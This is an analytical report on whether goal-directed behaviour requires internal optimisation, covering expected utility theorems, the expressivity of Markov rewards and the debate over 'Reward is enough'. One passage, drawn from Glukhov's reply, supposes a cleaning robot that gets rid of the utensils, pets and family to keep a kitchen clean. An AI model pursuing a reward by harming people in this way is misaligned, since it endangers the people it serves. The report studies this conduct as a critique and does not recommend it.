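# Whether goal-directed behaviour requires optimisation

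## What "optimisation" and "goal-directed" mean

Behaviour is goal-directed if it tends to bring about some result and adjusts when circumstances change or when the result gains or loses value. Examples include a driver taking another road home because a bridge has collapsed, and a cat circling a hedge to reach a bird. To optimise is to make some score as high as possible, or to look for the option that does so. On the standard account in economics, decision theory and much of artificial intelligence (AI), an agent, meaning anything that perceives and acts, pursues a goal by choosing the course of action that scores best.

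Writers disagree about whether every pursuit of a goal has to work like that. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as what happens in brains and trained neural networks. Much of it arises because different writers use "optimisation" to mean three different things.

### Three ways to reach a lit room

Suppose one room on a dark office floor has its light on. Three small machines set off for it from the lift, and all of them arrive.

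The *route planner* has a map. It lists the possible routes, gives each a score (100 points for ending in the lit room, minus one point for every metre) and drives the route with the highest score.

The *response table* holds one instruction for each place on the floor, such as "turn left" at the lift and "go straight on" at the fire door. It has no map and no scores. The instructions come from training, in which a program tried thousands of tables, kept the ones that brought the machine to the lit room soonest, made small changes to them and tried again. The best table went into the machine, and the training stopped.

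The *light follower* has left and right light sensors at the front and a motor on each side. Each sensor is wired to the motor on the opposite side, so when more light comes from the left, the right wheel spins faster and the machine turns left. The person who built it never tried a different wiring.

Each of these machines has a *maximising description*, meaning that its behaviour maximises some function, whatever happens inside. This is a very weak property. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) notes that even a bottle cap arguably has one, since one can always write down a function that gives 1 if the cap does what it does and 0 otherwise.

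Only the route planner is an *internal optimiser*, a system that itself compares options by a score and picks the best it finds. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for such systems, which must search through possible outputs, plans or strategies and explicitly represent an objective. For them, whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, so its behaviour alone is not enough to tell. The light follower compares two sensor readings, but it never compares courses of action.

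The response table is a *product of optimisation*, because a process that favoured high scores shaped it. Natural selection is another such process. The bottle cap is also a product of optimisation, because a designer searched through possible tools for one that would keep water in a bottle, though the cap itself searches for nothing. By the same reasoning, one could call any well-designed machine a product of optimisation, including the route planner and the light follower. How much a designer must try out and discard before the term applies is a question of degree. The clear cases are those like the response table, which the scoring process shaped almost entirely.

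A system can be both a product of optimisation and an optimiser itself, and the score it was selected on may differ from the score it optimises. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution, which to a first approximation selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness (their success, and that of their relatives, in passing on genes). Most of the resulting organisms, such as plants, carry out ready-made heuristics. Human brains also search for ways to get what people want, which is seldom to spread their genes; some people decide to have no children. The paper offers this comparison only as an evocative analogy that would not survive close scrutiny.

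### Moving the lamp

While nothing changes, all three machines look equally purposeful. If someone carries the lamp to another room, the light follower turns and follows it. The route planner also goes to the new room once it has an updated map, but the response table drives to the old room and stops there. If the lit room then becomes too hot for the machines, reaching it is a bad result. A new scoring rule is enough to send the route planner elsewhere, while the other two behave as before.

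| | Has a maximising description | Compares options by a score | Owes its behaviour to a scoring process | Follows a moved lamp | Avoids the lit room once it is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | yes | yes | hardly | yes, with a new map | yes, with a new scoring rule |
| Response table | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Light follower | yes | no | hardly | yes | no |

The light follower therefore has part of what goal-directed behaviour requires without being an internal optimiser. But its ability to adjust is limited. If a glass partition blocks the corridor, the light follower will press against the glass, while the route planner can find a way round.

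Shah, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, makes a similar comparison with noughts and crosses. One program reads the rules and uses minimax, a method that works out the best move on the assumption that the opponent will also play as well as possible. Another looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The minimax program then still plays perfectly, but the table loses to almost anybody. Shah concludes that to credit a system with a goal is to predict how it will behave in new circumstances. He also holds that search by a score is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a goal. A program that searches for actions whose names begin with the letter A has a score but hardly has a goal, while he thinks many people are goal-directed without choosing actions by a goal stored in the brain. Hubinger and colleagues,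 by contrast, write of an objective function stored in the human brain. Neither work defends its claim about people at any length, but experiments on people could test such claims.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter criterion by defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that blocks a pipe fails the test, since it would not change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat also fails, because if someone converted the heater into a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same about a trained system that has stopped learning, like the response table. *Breaking Down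 Goal-Directed Behaviour* (Sourbut, 2022) similarly describes a slow process outside the actor that does something like deliberating and builds the results into the actor's reflexes. If this is right, some goal-directed behaviour depends on optimisation that took place earlier and elsewhere.

### Goals, objectives and expected utility

A *goal*, in the broad sense, is a result that an agent's behaviour tends to bring about. An *objective* is more definite. It is a function, to be maximised, that scores outcomes, states or histories. For example, "reach the lit room" is a goal, while "one hundred points for the lit room, minus one per metre" is an objective. The objective carries much more information, because it ranks every route against every other and determines how long a detour is worth making. An agent can reach a goal and be finished with it, but with an objective there may always be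 a higher score to look for.

Three further terms describe an agent over time. A *history* is the sequence of everything the agent has observed and done. A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation or after each history. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives at each step, as a signal of how good its present situation is. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) explains these terms with a guessing game. In each round someone tosses two coins, and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. A right guess earns a dollar and a wrong guess earns nothing. The history is the list of guesses, tosses and winnings so far. "Always guess 1" is a policy, and it is the best one if the coins are fair, because one head comes up half the time and the other two results a quarter of the time each. A more elaborate policy is to count the heads in the history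 and change the guess if the coins seem biased. If each coin lands heads four times in five, two heads will come up in 64 per cent of rounds and one head in only 32 per cent, so a player who kept guessing 1 would earn half as much on average as one who switched to guessing 2.

Most choices have uncertain results, and the usual way to score them is by *expected utility*. The *utility* of an outcome is a number for how good it is by the agent's standard. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

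EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is the act, the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of *o* if the agent performs *a*, and U(o) is the utility of *o*.

Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and not getting it has utility 0. A mouse that sets off to the right gets the cheese if it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or if it slips and the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). The expected utility of going right is therefore 0.70, and that of going left is 0.30, so a mouse that maximises expected utility goes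 right. If the cheese is moved so that it is on the right with probability 0.1 instead, the two expected utilities swap, and a mouse that learns of the change will go left.

We can use the sum to work out which way the mouse should go, given its utilities, without assuming that the mouse does any sums itself. A mouse that simply ran towards the stronger smell of cheese might make the same choice in both cases.

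### How intelligence came to be defined by maximisation

The idea that a rational agent maximises expected utility is older than AI. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* credits its formal statement to Ramsey in 1931 and to von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1947. AI began with a different definition, which McCarthy proposed in 1958 and Newell restated in 1981: an agent should take any action that it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. This rule uses goals without scoring outcomes. It also doesn't specify how to choose between two actions that both reach the goal, or what to do when no action is guaranteed to reach it. Expected utility covers both cases, which probably explains much of its appeal.

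Legg and Hutter made the best-known attempt to define intelligence along these lines. They started from ten definitions by psychologists, found a common emphasis on success and adaptation, and condensed them into one sentence, which says that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals in many different environments. Their sentence does not involve a maximum. They introduced one when they asked how a tester could let an arbitrary agent know what the goal is. Building the goal in would limit each agent to a single goal, and explaining it in words would exclude dogs and cats. So they added a reward signal, as an animal trainer would, and the agent's goal became to collect as much reward as it could.

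This is a sensible way to set up a test, but it gives little support to the view that goals are things to be maximised, because the reward signal was chosen for being flexible and simple. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" with no objective at all, but they set the case aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That may be true of an agent that does nothing with its intelligence. It is much less plausible for an agent that acts skilfully and purposefully but has no score that it tries to raise, and the definition does not cover that possibility separately.

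With rewards in place, the measure follows in a few steps. Take an environment μ and an agent with policy π, and let V(π, μ) be the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there, on the condition that no environment ever pays out more than 1 in total. Do this for every environment that a computer program could describe. Then add up the results, giving simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

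K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one whose description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores poorly because it excels only at chess, which is a rather complex environment and so has little weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment compatible with its history and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K exactly.

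AIXI is an internal optimiser by definition. But the measure depends only on which actions follow which histories, and Legg and Hutter state that it "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent". An infinite table listing all of AIXI's choices would get the same score. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still treats their definition as one of the main candidates. Earlier criticisms include *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), which starts from the phrase about achieving goals to show what is problematic in it.

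Russell and Subramanian had a more practical worry, that real machines need time to compute. A chess program that always works out the perfect move may take 10^50 times longer than the game allows, and it will lose on time. They therefore replace the perfect agent with the best program for a given machine. They define the value V(l, M, **E**) of a program *l* as the average utility of what happens when a machine M runs it across a set **E** of environments, weighted by each environment's probability. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that the machine can run has a higher value. For instance, at least one of the chess programs that fit into eight megabytes of memory must have the best expected results under tournament rules, even if nobody knows which.

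Such a program can be simple inside. Russell and Subramanian consider a letter-sorting machine that can use several procedures to read an address, each with its own running time and quality. They prove that when the machine faces a fixed, known deadline, the best program consists of a single procedure, the highest-quality one that finishes in time. For example, if the procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, a machine with a 6-second deadline should run only the 5-second procedure. The designer compares the procedures before the first letter arrives. The chosen procedure may be a neural network that maps an image of the address to a bin. Russell and Subramanian therefore place the utility function outside the agent, as a statement of the designer's problem, and say that an agent may contain a representation of it but doesn't need to.

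Both definitions, then, are ways to grade a system from outside. A high grade means that the system does well by some score. If someone found the system by searching for high grades, it is also a product of optimisation. Either way, the system may or may not be an internal optimiser.

### The intentional stance and the main positions

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes a way of assigning goals from outside that he calls the *intentional stance*. One treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. The method works on people, on chess computers and, to a modest extent, on thermostats. One could also suppose that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but this adds no new predictions. Dennett holds that whether the stance succeeds with a given system is an objective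 fact, and that a system whose behaviour it predicts reliably and extensively really has beliefs and desires. His proposal is related to the maximising description but demands more, because the attributed goals must help predict what the system will do as well as fit what it has done.

The positions in the dispute differ roughly by which meaning of optimisation they rely on. Many decision theorists hold that pursuing goals consistently is the same as maximising, and that an agent who fails to maximise can be led through a series of choices that leaves it worse off. Their critics answer that some function can be found to fit any behaviour, so saying that an agent maximises something is not very informative unless the allowed functions are restricted. Others, who start from feedback devices, reflexes and rules of thumb, maintain that a system can pursue a goal without comparing options, although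 many of them would grant that evolution, training or a designer did some optimising beforehand. The most far-reaching view is that some purposes are not objectives of any kind. On this view, a mathematician or a good friend acts by the standards of mathematics or friendship, without trying to maximise any quantity.

This report begins with theorems about maximising descriptions and the argument from exploitation, which together determine how strong the formal case for maximisation is. It next covers decision rules that stop short of the maximum and models of purpose from control theory and biology, which bear on whether an agent needs to be an internal optimiser. It then turns to the philosophical case for acting from practices and the question of whether an agent that reflected on its objectives would give them up. It ends with experiments on search programs that have no target, on animals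 and people (with tests that separate goals from habits), on the insides of trained neural networks, and on language models, for which researchers have begun to build formal measures of goal-directedness.

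## Theorems on which behaviour can be described as maximisation

Even a bottle cap's behaviour can be described as maximising some function. Computer scientists have also proved that no reward function of the usual kind fits a task as simple as "always go in the same direction". Both results are correct, and they don't conflict because they allow different functions. They concern only whether behaviour can be described as maximisation, so neither can show whether a system compares options internally or what process shaped it.

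### Preferences that fit a utility function

The central theorem in this area, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, derives numbers from an agent's preferences. The agent compares *lotteries*, which give each possible outcome a probability. An even chance of a week by the sea or a week at home is a lottery, and so is a week by the sea for certain. The theorem requires the agent's preferences to meet four conditions, or axioms, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains using fruit and chocolate as examples.

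- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. To be indifferent is to judge that either would do equally well. The axiom rules out having no judgement at all.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A when an equal chance of some third thing accompanies both. Someone who prefers the sea to the mountains must also prefer "heads the sea, tails home" to "heads the mountains, tails home".
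- *Continuity*: if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The utilities come from the agent's preferences between gambles. We can give the best outcome, the sea, a utility of 1 and the worst, home, a utility of 0. Continuity implies that some gamble between the sea and home is as good as the mountains for certain. If that gamble offers a 60 per cent chance of the sea, the mountains get a utility of 0.6. Independence then lets us substitute the gamble for the mountains wherever they occur. For instance, an 80 per cent chance of the mountains, and otherwise home, is as good as a 48 per cent chance of the sea (0.8 × 0.6), so the agent would prefer a 50 per cent chance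 of the sea. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. We could move the zero or change the size of the unit, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and still describe the same preferences.

This is a *representation theorem*, which means it proves that numbers can represent preferences of a certain shape. It does not prove that the agent has these numbers anywhere inside it. We worked out the utility of the mountains from what the agent preferred, and the agent may have arrived at its preferences by habit, by feeling or by following a list. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a work on decision theory, concludes that if we define utility this way, an agent that always chooses what it most prefers maximises expected utility by construction. There is little point in advising such an agent to maximise, but advising it to obey the axioms has some content.

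The axioms exclude some preferences. A judge who can't rank a more just sentence against a more merciful one, and isn't indifferent between them, violates completeness. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as a philosopher's example of values that resist comparison, and note that Aumann developed a version of the theory without this axiom in 1962. Psychologists such as Kahneman and Tversky have also found many ways people's choices depart from the theory. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour that emerges in its pursuit. A person might have a goal that satisfies every axiom and pursue it badly.

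### Why any behaviour maximises something

The theorem has this much content only if we settle in advance what counts as an outcome. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows what happens if an outcome may be a whole history. Take any policy whatever, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 if it doesn't.

The policy scores 1 at every step, and no policy can do better. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that merely twitches. If a robot alternately twitches its left and right arms, it scores ten out of ten over ten steps. A robot that stopped once to plug itself into a charger would score nine, so by this standard the twitching robot is the better maximiser.

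A robot that twitches at random can be described as maximising a function that gives 1 to every twitch it has some chance of making. But a robot that only ever twitched its left arm would get the same score, because a random mixture of actions never does better on average than the best action in the mixture. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of rock, paper, scissors, where no reward that depends only on the present step makes "play each with equal probability" the only best policy. Behaviour that can be described as maximisation therefore does as well as possible by some function, but other behaviour may do equally well, and all behaviour maximises a function that gives everything the same score.

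Shah also explains how this is consistent with the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. If we know the policy and nothing is left to chance, there are no lotteries, and the axioms require only that preferences be transitive. An observer can always rank the history the agent brings about above the others it could have brought about. This is possible even when the agent's preferences seem circular. Suppose a shopper pays a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry and a third to swap the cherry for a banana. As preferences about fruit, these are circular. But a banana after three swaps is a different history from a banana at the start, and perhaps the shopper likes swapping. Money-pump arguments, which hold that such trades exploit the shopper, work only if this reading is ruled out.

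Shah was responding to the argument that an advanced AI much more intelligent than people would show no inconsistency that we could notice, so we should model it as an expected utility maximiser, and that such maximisers are dangerous. He replies that the twitching robot is also an expected utility maximiser, so the theorem cannot show that an intelligent system will pursue goals. He leaves open that people may build goal-directed systems for other reasons. Control theorists face the same problem with linear controllers.

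### Limits on what the function may refer to

One reply is that the function should score only the state of the world, not the route to it. The post *a simple toy coherence theorem* does this for a deterministic world in which only the state at some final time has value.

Suppose a machine can go to either the kitchen or the library, starting from the lift or the stairs. It goes to the kitchen from the lift and to the library from the stairs. If this policy maximises a value that depends only on the final room, the choice at the lift implies that the kitchen is worth at least as much as the library, and the choice at the stairs implies that the library is worth at least as much as the kitchen. The two rooms must then have equal value, but every other policy also maximises a function that values them equally. A policy of going to the kitchen from both places would also maximise a function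 that gives the kitchen a higher value.

This restriction allows behaviour to count against the claim that an agent maximises something. It also brings maximising closer to goal-directed behaviour, because an agent that passes the test steers towards the same result from different starting points. But it excludes everyone who cares how a result comes about, such as a marathon runner who wants to reach the finishing line by running rather than by taxi. People who keep promises or play fair also have purposes of this kind, and the theorem does not imply that they are making a mistake.

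Anyone who relies on the restriction therefore needs a reason to think that the agent cares only about final results. The agent's origin may provide one, since a training process that grades final results will tend to discard systems that go round in circles, and natural selection tends to eliminate animals that waste energy. But the conclusion then depends mostly on the agent being a product of optimisation, and little on the theorem. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, grants that some utility function fits any behaviour but still maintains that there is a force towards goal-directedness. It argues that an agent does best by assigning consistent values to whatever it cares about and maximising their expected sum. This claim about what benefits an agent needs an argument beyond the representation theorem.

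Another reply is to require that the function be simpler than the behaviour it describes. A full list of a strong chess program's moves in every position would be far too long to write down, whereas "it plays to win", together with the rules of chess, is short and lets us predict much of its play. Shah's function for the twitching robot fails this requirement, because "left, right, repeat" is already a complete description of the behaviour, and the function has to contain that description and add an instruction to maximise.

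This restores prediction, which Dennett also required of the intentional stance. It separates the chess program from the twitching robot without forbidding preferences about the route. But the length of a description depends partly on the language used and, in practice, on the observer. People who don't know how a laptop works, for example, may find it easiest to predict its behaviour by supposing that it wants things. A short description of the play also does not reveal the mechanism, as the two programs for noughts and crosses illustrate.

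### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

The opposite kind of result comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. Researchers often assume what Sutton called the *reward hypothesis*, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a number the agent receives. They nearly always use a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the present step.

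In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a Markov reward can express. They defend making reward independent of history mainly because economics, psychology and biology also treat reward as the immediate worth of a situation, and because there are so many histories that an agent could hardly learn a separate reward for each. In their setup, a designer, Alice, sets the reward, and a learner, Bob, maximises it. Alice might specify her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that Bob might go through. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all tie for the highest expected total reward and every other policy gets less.

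They prove that each of these kinds of task includes cases that no Markov reward can express. If Alice wants just one policy that depends only on the present state, she can simply reward Bob with +1 whenever he does what the policy prescribes and −1 whenever he doesn't, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) explains. Even then, she cannot distinguish this policy from one that differs only in a room Bob never enters, because both receive the same reward.

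A Markov reward may fail to describe behaviour when several policies are acceptable. Suppose Bob may cross a grid of squares in any direction, so long as he never turns. A Markov reward depends only on his current square and his current step. If going north everywhere and going east everywhere both earn the maximum, then steps north and east must both be optimal in every square, so Bob also earns the maximum by zigzagging between north and east. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the exact condition. A set of policies is the set of best policies for some Markov reward only if it contains every policy that can be formed by choosing, in each state, from a fixed set of actions. "Never turn" fails this condition because the actions allowed in each square depend on the previous step.

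The smallest example has two rooms. A machine alternates between the left room and the right room whatever it does, so it visits both equally often. In each room it presses button 1 or button 2, and the task is to press different buttons in the two rooms. The policy "12" presses 1 on the left and 2 on the right, and the other policies are named the same way. Policies 12 and 21 are acceptable, while 11 and 22 are not.

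Let L1 and L2 be the rewards for the two buttons in the left room, and R1 and R2 those in the right room. If V is what a policy earns in one round of both rooms, then

V(11) + V(22) = (L1 + R1) + (L2 + R2)

V(12) + V(21) = (L1 + R2) + (L2 + R1)

V(11) + V(22) and V(12) + V(21) are sums of the same four numbers, so they are equal. But if policies 12 and 21 each earned more than both 11 and 22, V(12) + V(21) would be larger. Therefore, no Markov reward can rank both acceptable policies, 12 and 21, above both unacceptable ones, 11 and 22. Discounting later rewards doesn't change this, since it only multiplies everything earned in the left room by one constant and everything earned in the right room by another.

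If the reward is 5 for pressing button 1 on the left, 5 for pressing button 2 on the right, and nothing otherwise, policy 12 earns 10 and policies 11 and 22 earn 5 each. Policy 21 earns nothing, though it should be just as good as 12. Any change to the rewards that makes 21 and 12 tie for the highest total makes 11 and 22 tie with them too.

A looser standard, which lets acceptable policies earn different totals as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one, helps in some cases. If 11, 12 and 21 are acceptable and 22 is not, Alice can give a reward of 1 for button 1 and 0 for button 2. The acceptable policies then earn 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one earns 0. The looser standard doesn't help with the original task, because the two sums are equal whatever rewards she chooses.

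To find out how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most of which had four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They caution that the trends may depend on the environments they chose, and random sets of policies are also a poor sample of the tasks people care about. They also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment or shows that none exists. A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so the designer needs to know which environment the agent will be in.

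### Rewards that depend on history

The obstacle in the two-room example disappears if the reward can depend on past events. For example, the reward in the right room can be 1 if the machine presses a different button from the one it last pressed in the left room, and 0 if it presses the same one. Policies 12 and 21 then receive 1 per round, and policies 11 and 22 receive 0. On the grid, it is enough to reward every step that continues in the previous direction.

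Bowling and colleagues show that this always works for preferences that satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Such preferences give every history *h* a utility u(h). At each step, pay the agent the amount by which that step has changed the utility:

reward for step *t* after history *h* = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

After three steps the total reward is (u₁ − u₀) + (u₂ − u₁) + (u₃ − u₂) = u₃ − u₀. The middle terms cancel however long the history is, so the agent that collects the most reward also brings about the best history.

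Shah's result does not conflict with that of Abel and colleagues, because his function is also a reward that depends on history. They also use different tests. Shah requires only that nothing score higher than the actual behaviour, while Abel and colleagues require the reward to separate everything acceptable from everything else. For example, a machine that follows policy 12 maximises some Markov reward, although no Markov reward expresses the task of pressing different buttons.

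Rewards of this general kind are hard to compute. Twenty choices between two buttons produce more than a million possible histories, and Bowling and colleagues note that limited agents and observers may be unable to compute the reward at all. Often, though, adding a little memory is enough to make a Markov reward work. In the two-room task, the reward becomes Markov again if we count the last button pressed as part of the machine's present situation. Whether a task fits a Markov reward therefore depends partly on how much we include in the description of the present.

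### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues then asked exactly what preferences must be like for a Markov reward to represent them. Their answer adds a fifth axiom to the four, with the forbidding name of temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires that for any step *t* and any two continuations A and B,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step *t*. An earlier step may shrink the difference between two continuations, or wipe it out, but it may never reverse it. If γ is 1 for every step, the agent is also indifferent about where a delay falls. Suppose a coin decides whether you spend the evening at a good concert or a dull lecture, and you must decide beforehand which of them will have a long queue. You face the same chance of queuing either way, so by this axiom you shouldn't mind which you choose.

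Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward *r* such that the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The two-room task breaks the fifth axiom. Pressing 2 on the right is better than pressing 1 if button 1 was pressed on the left, but worse if button 2 was. No γ between 0 and 1 can reverse a comparison in this way. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* had reached a related result, that a plain sum of rewards is enough only if preferences also satisfy additivity. Without additivity, even preferences that don't depend on the past may need a second signal that multiplies later rewards.

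The result is a list of conditions under which the reward hypothesis is true, and one can check whether any particular goal meets them. The conditions exclude goals whose values are incomparable or have no common measure. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that anyone who writes a goal as a reward has already rejected such goals, and it asks researchers to be aware of what they may be giving up.

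### Goals that break the other axioms

Memory fixes a failure of the fifth axiom but not of the first four, because preferences that violate those have no utility to divide into rewards.

Goals with a constraint can violate the independence axiom. Say a taxi firm wants the highest average takings but may use no more than 10 units of energy per trip on average. A slow route earns 10 pounds and uses 10 units. A fast route earns 14 pounds but uses 12 units, so the firm prefers the slow route. Now let a coin decide whether the customer wants this trip or a short one that earns 6 pounds and uses 8 units. With the fast route, the firm averages 10 pounds and stays within the limit at 10 units. With the slow route, it averages only 8 pounds. The firm now prefers the fast route, but independence requires its preference to stay the same when both options are mixed with the same alternative. Bowling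 and colleagues construct a similar case, and another in which a constraint violates continuity.

Continuity also fails for *lexicographic* goals, which rank options by one consideration and use the next only to break ties. A traveller who puts safety first in this way prefers a safe, fast journey to a safe, slow one, and either to an unsafe one. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst journeys to be exactly as good as the middle one. No such gamble exists, because no gain in speed makes up for even a tiny chance of the unsafe journey. Hausner showed in 1953 that if one drops continuity, several numbers compared in order of priority can replace the single utility.

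If an agent dislikes risk, its best action can depend on what it has already received. For example, an agent might receive 0 or 1 by the toss of a coin and then choose whether to take another 0 or another 1. It scores each strategy by the average total minus three times the variance, a measure of how widely the totals spread. If it always takes 1, its total is 1 or 2, and it scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. If it takes the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1, and it scores 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute this dependence on the past to the fifth axiom and solve the problem by including the amount already received in the present state.

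That solution reproduces the behaviour in this one game, but the rule itself also breaks independence. Under it, the agent prefers 2 for certain to 1 for certain. But an even chance of 2 or nothing scores 1 − 3 = −2, while an even chance of 1 or nothing scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the agent prefers the chance of the smaller prize. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises the question of whether objectives that violate the axioms are themselves unreasonable. I think most readers would say this one is, but the taxi firm's budget and the traveller's priorities are much easier to defend.

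### A catalogue of goal languages

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) collect results like these and compare rewards to sentences. The meaning of a reward is the set of preferences it conveys. Very different numbers can convey the same preferences, so the numbers have no meaning of their own. Someone training for a marathon might give herself an extra reward for each day she runs faster than the day before. If there is no penalty for getting slower, her best plan is to slow down and improve again, over and over. If she sets a matching penalty, the extra rewards leave her best plan unchanged, so two runners with different rewards may behave identically. This is another reason not to infer an agent's inner workings from a maximising description.

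They also compare formal "languages" for stating a goal. The table lists some of them, with a plain description of each.

| Goal language | What a goal looks like | Range, according to Abel and Ho |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | collect as much as possible, step by step | the standard of comparison |
| First-order logic | make a statement true, such as "the box is in the van" | same as Markov reward |
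| Constrained | collect as much as possible within a limit | greater |
| Lexicographic | put one consideration strictly before another | greater |
| Satisficing | reach a level that is good enough | greater |
| Risk-sensitive | take account of the spread of results | greater |
| Temporal logic | bring events about in a certain order | greater |

Describing satisficing requires a richer language, even though a satisficer aims for less than the maximum. For example, an animal that needs ten berries gains nothing from an eleventh, so the value of a berry depends on how many the animal has already eaten. A Markov reward cannot express this dependence unless the present state includes the count.

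Some goals that Markov reward cannot express can still be described as maximisation. The animal with the berries maximises a function that gives 1 to every history with at least ten berries and 0 to the rest. The lexicographic traveller is a more serious exception, because when outcomes involve chance, no single utility function fits the traveller's preferences, however much of the history it refers to. One could still say that the traveller maximises a list of numbers in order of priority, but this requires allowing another class of functions. Abel and Ho suspect that any account of goals that relates to experience will reduce to preferences of some kind. Even if they are right, preferences need not be complete or continuous, so it would not follow that every goal is an objective.

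### Whether reward is enough for intelligence

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes a bolder proposal, that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Its example is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To do well, the robot would need perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, memory to recall where things are, language to predict mess from conversation, and social intelligence to persuade children to make less mess. Unlike the reward hypothesis, which is about what a reward can express, this proposal is about what the pursuit of reward would produce. It therefore mainly concerns products of optimisation, and the theorems above can neither prove nor refute it.

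Glukhov (2022) answers in *Reward is not enough* that the robot could just as well keep the kitchen clean permanently by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent this, a designer has to add constraints and revise them when a parakeet or a toddler arrives. The robot can't learn by trial and error that it must not kill. Real tasks also involve several conflicting aims, and somebody has to decide how to trade them off. For Glukhov, much of the intelligence therefore comes from the person who designs the reward.

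The example shows that a robot can score highly for cleanliness without the abilities on the list, since a robot that has removed the children doesn't need to be tactful with them. But another reward might still require those abilities. A defender can always propose a better reward, and Glukhov admits that one could build the constraints into it.

Glukhov's argument about people bears more directly on maximising descriptions. He claims that a typical innovator can expect little or no reward, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society, and that typical criminals earn less over their lives than they could have earned honestly. If the reward is money, these people are not maximising it. One can add other motives, such as a sense of calling or personal fulfilment, but Glukhov objects that it then becomes impossible to say what they maximise or how they know they are doing so. This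 is Shah's difficulty again, because a function that includes every motive will fit whatever people do. Evidence can refute the claim that people maximise a narrower function, and perhaps does in these cases.

Whether behaviour can be described as maximisation therefore depends on which functions are allowed. If functions of the whole history are allowed, such a description always exists, even for a twitching robot. But some clear and sometimes quite sensible purposes cannot be expressed as maximising a Markov reward or a function of the final state alone. Saying that an agent maximises something is informative only if one also specifies the kind of function, and that choice needs a defence that the representation theorems do not provide.

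## Arguments that agents who do not maximise can be exploited

According to the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility. The theorem gives no reason to expect that any agent satisfies the axioms. The usual reason given is that an agent that violates one can be exploited through a *money pump*, a series of trades that it finds acceptable one by one but that leaves it with something worse than it could have kept.

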